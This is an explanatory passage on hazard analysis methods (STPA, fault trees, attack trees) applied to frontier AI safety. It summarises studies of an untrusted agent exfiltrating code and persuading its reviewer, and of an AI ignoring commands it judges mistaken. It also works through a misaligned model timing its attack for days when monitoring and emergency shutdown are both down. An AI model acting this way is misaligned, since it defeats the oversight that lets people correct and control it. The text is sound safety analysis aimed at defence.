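Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its representation of the current situation. The process model in the lander's software wrongly represented the lander as already on the ground.

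1. **Define the losses and hazards.** In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This differs from the usual meaning of a source of harm.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who controls what, through which commands, and what feedback they receive.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks four questions about each command. Could it cause a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, if the controller gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon?
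4. **Work out the loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why a controller might act unsafely, or why a correct command might have no effect.

Suppose an AI company must decide whether to release a model after testing. The loss is deaths from a cyberattack on hospitals. The hazard is that the public can use a model with dangerous hacking skills and inadequate safeguards. A testing team reports to a release committee, the committee approves or refuses the release, and a product team puts approved models online and connects them to tools. The four questions about the command "approve the release" might have these answers.

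| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee doesn't approve an update that would repair a safeguard in a model already in use. |
| Given | The committee approves a model with dangerous skills and weak safeguards. |
| Wrong time or order | The committee approves the model before the testing team has finished. |
| Wrong duration | The approval remains in force after new tools have made the model more capable. |

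The situation in the last row could arise without anyone making a mistake in their own job. The testing team runs every test correctly, with the standard tools, and reports that the model is below the company's danger threshold. The committee approves it. Six months later, the product team connects the model to better tools at customers' request. No rule requires the product team to tell the committee, so the committee's process model is out of date.

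An analyst who considered only the test's chance of failing to detect a dangerous capability would miss this route to harm, because the capability didn't exist when the team ran the test. The remedy is a rule that each approval covers only the tools used in testing and expires when those tools change.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company whose staff do research with an AI agent they don't fully trust. The danger was that the agent would send secret code outside the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation. Mylius identified six possible losses, drew on a list of 18 hazards, and traced one hazard to four unsafe control actions.

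The resulting scenarios combine technical and human causes. In one, staff notice an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure, and the security team lacks the authority to insist on it. In another, a software bug disables a safeguard and nobody checks. In a third, the agent persuades the person who reviews its work to trust it.

The analysis identified several causes that the safety case had not covered, but the safety case was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The delayed shutdown now looks realistic. OpenAI's staff also let a test continue after the June 2026 alert, but the known reason was a misjudgement, not commercial pressure.

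*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* examined a simpler arrangement, in which people operate a system that contains an AI. It went through each part of the control loop and asked how an advanced AI might make control inadequate. Some of the answers have little to do with dangerous capabilities:

- People see that they should switch the AI off, but they depend on it too much to do so.
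- Governments relax safety rules because no accident has happened, although the reason may have been luck.
- Operators overestimate the AI and give it work that is beyond its ability.
- The AI ignores a command because it has a better understanding of the system's purpose than the person who gave the command.

The paper tests its list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and reports that the list was easy to apply. This was a weak test, because the people who wrote the list invented the case and did the analysis themselves. The paper also leaves out interactions among several AI agents, which were central to the July breach. It recognises that people may be unable to control some future AI at all, but suggests that the analysis could still help in that case by showing designers that they should not build the system.

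Unlike those two studies, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with another method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, an analyst lists how each step of a process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. The analyst then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. For example, scores of 8, 3 and 5 give a priority of 120.

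The researchers applied both methods to products that generate images from text, after interviewing 8 experts and holding workshops with 15 artists.

| Stage | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

STPA found the same number of problems as the other method, but some were of a different kind. For example, the team that sets the rules for filtering data might send them to the product team too late. The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better, since neither list was meant to be complete. The same researcher also led both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other.

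Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, make a stronger claim. They write that in every comparison with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many others, at a lower cost. None of these AI studies tested that claim by building a fault tree for the same system.

Companies may also be reluctant to use STPA. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. They valued the structure of both STPA and FMEA, but said that companies reward teams for launching products and that STPA would require more cooperation between teams than FMEA. These were first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

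Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later used STPA on an infection warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and an image generator in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). The four steps worked for all three, but needed changes to deal with problems such as models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. STPA need not take much work. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

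### Pathways that nobody listed

STPA's questions may help analysts think of pathways missing from a fault tree, but they can't guarantee a complete list either. An analyst who leaves an outside contractor off the control diagram won't ask what happens if the contractor acts too late.

A method that ecologists use to count animals can give analysts a rough estimate of how many pathways they have missed. Suppose two teams study the same system separately. The first lists 20 pathways, the second lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found half of all pathways, the total is 15 / 0.5 = 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about 5 are missing.

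This assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. But people with similar training tend to think of the same pathways, so the true number missing is probably higher. The method also can't count pathways that no team could yet imagine, which may include some of the most dangerous ones for advanced AI.

### Feedback and slow drift

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. In Leveson's account, the ship was not on its usual route, and the crew had filled tanks at the front to lower the bow to the height of the loading ramp. The officer who was supposed to make sure the doors were closed had left early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. Each decision was an ordinary response to a local problem.

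A fault tree could include an event such as "the officer doesn't check the doors", but it would not show how skipping the check became normal. Gradual change is hard to represent with events that either happen or don't.

Feedback is harder still. Suppose an AI company's staff have 480 minutes a day to check alerts about its agents. With 48 alerts a day, they can spend 10 minutes on each. As the agents take on more work, the number of alerts rises to 480 a day, which leaves one minute for each. The staff now miss more real problems and so confirm fewer incidents. Managers take the drop as good news and give the agents more work, which produces more alerts.

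In a fault tree, all this is a single event, "detection fails". If its probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 since the analyst drew the tree, every cut set that contains it is four times as likely, assuming the other probabilities are unchanged. The analyst can update the number, but a standard fault tree can't contain the loop, because an event can't be one of its own causes. An STPA diagram includes feedback, so it could prompt the analyst to ask whether managers can tell a fall in incidents from a fall in detection, but it wouldn't predict how quickly the situation would get worse.

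Gradual disempowerment involves similar loops across a whole society. For a single organisation, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* recommends regular audits and a review of every significant change, because weakened controls may be visible before anything triggers an accident. It also cites Leveson's warning that investigators too often fix the trigger but not the weakened controls.

### An opponent who chooses

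A thief chooses where to attack, which makes theft different from a mechanical failure such as a stuck relief valve. Touzet and colleagues use the term "threat modelling" for risk modelling that accounts for someone who intends harm. Suppose a thief can try one of three ways to steal a model. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Chance of success now | After the company secures its supplier |
|---|---|---|
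| Hack the company's network | 2% | 2% |
| Bribe an employee | 4% | 4% |
| Break in through a supplier | 30% | 1% |
| **Thief chooses at random** | 12% | 2.3% |
| **Thief chooses the best route** | 30% | 4% |

Averaging the three routes understates the present risk from a well-informed thief by more than half. Securing the supplier is very worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce that risk to 1%, because the thief will turn to bribery instead. If the company had made its network impossible to hack and done nothing else, the thief's chance of success would still be 30%.

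Security analysts often use attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. These look like fault trees, but the top event is the attacker's goal and the analyst can label each step with its cost. At an OR gate the attacker takes the cheapest option, and at an AND gate the costs add up. Suppose breaking in through the supplier costs $50,000 and bribery costs $200,000. Hacking the network requires both a $300,000 software flaw and a $20,000 stolen password, for a total of $320,000. Closing the supplier's route raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $50,000 to $200,000, which would stop a thief with $100,000 but not a wealthy government.

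An opponent can also choose *when* to attack. Suppose a company's monitoring is out of order on 10% of days and, independently, its emergency shutdown is out of order on 10% of days. An attack on a random day would have a 1% chance of meeting neither safeguard. But a misaligned model that could tell when both were out of order might wait for such a day. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such day within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

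Multiplying the two failure rates therefore gives the right probability for an attack at a random time, but greatly underestimates the risk from an opponent that waits until both safeguards are down. The company could hide the state of its safeguards from the model, or suspend the model whenever either safeguard is out of order. It could also employ a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and base its estimate on the best attack the team finds, though this estimate will still be too low if the model finds a better attack.

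### Using trees and STPA together

Supporters of fault trees have a good reply to some of Leveson's criticism, because a basic event can be a design error or a bad decision as well as a broken part. A tree for the Mars Polar Lander could have joined "the legs produce a false signal" and "the software accepts the signal as a touchdown" under an AND gate. Given the design, both events were close to certain, so the tree would have shown a very high risk. The engineers already knew about the false signal. An analyst who asked what could make the engines stop too early might have connected it with the software, whichever type of diagram they used.

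The lander's accident report recommended fault trees and FMEA. Leveson objects that engineers developed these methods for hardware that wears out at random, and that the methods work poorly for design errors. Leveson and Thomas add that software and people don't fail randomly, so the probabilities in a fault tree have no sound basis.

But a probability can also express an analyst's uncertainty. A program either contains a particular error or doesn't, yet an analyst may reasonably think there is a 20% chance that it does. Such a judgement is much harder to check than a pump's failure rate.

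STPA avoids this difficulty by not producing probabilities, but a company that finds 40 unsafe control actions still has to decide which to deal with first. Mylius suggests prioritising the ones linked to the worst hazards, and argues that expert judgement without numbers may be the best available method when data are scarce. But a company that ignores likelihood may spend most of its effort on a severe problem that will almost certainly never occur.

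The methods can be combined. Touzet and colleagues recommend building scenarios in a form that allows later estimates of their probability. In the release example, suppose the company had estimated a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model because its tests missed something. STPA then reveals the route through new tools. If there is a 50% chance that the product team adds powerful tools, a 10% chance that they make the model dangerous, and an 80% chance that nobody tests it again, the new route has a probability of

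0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

If the two routes are independent, the total rises from 5% to about 9%. Requiring a new test before the product team adds any tools would remove most of the increase, if the test can detect the new capability.
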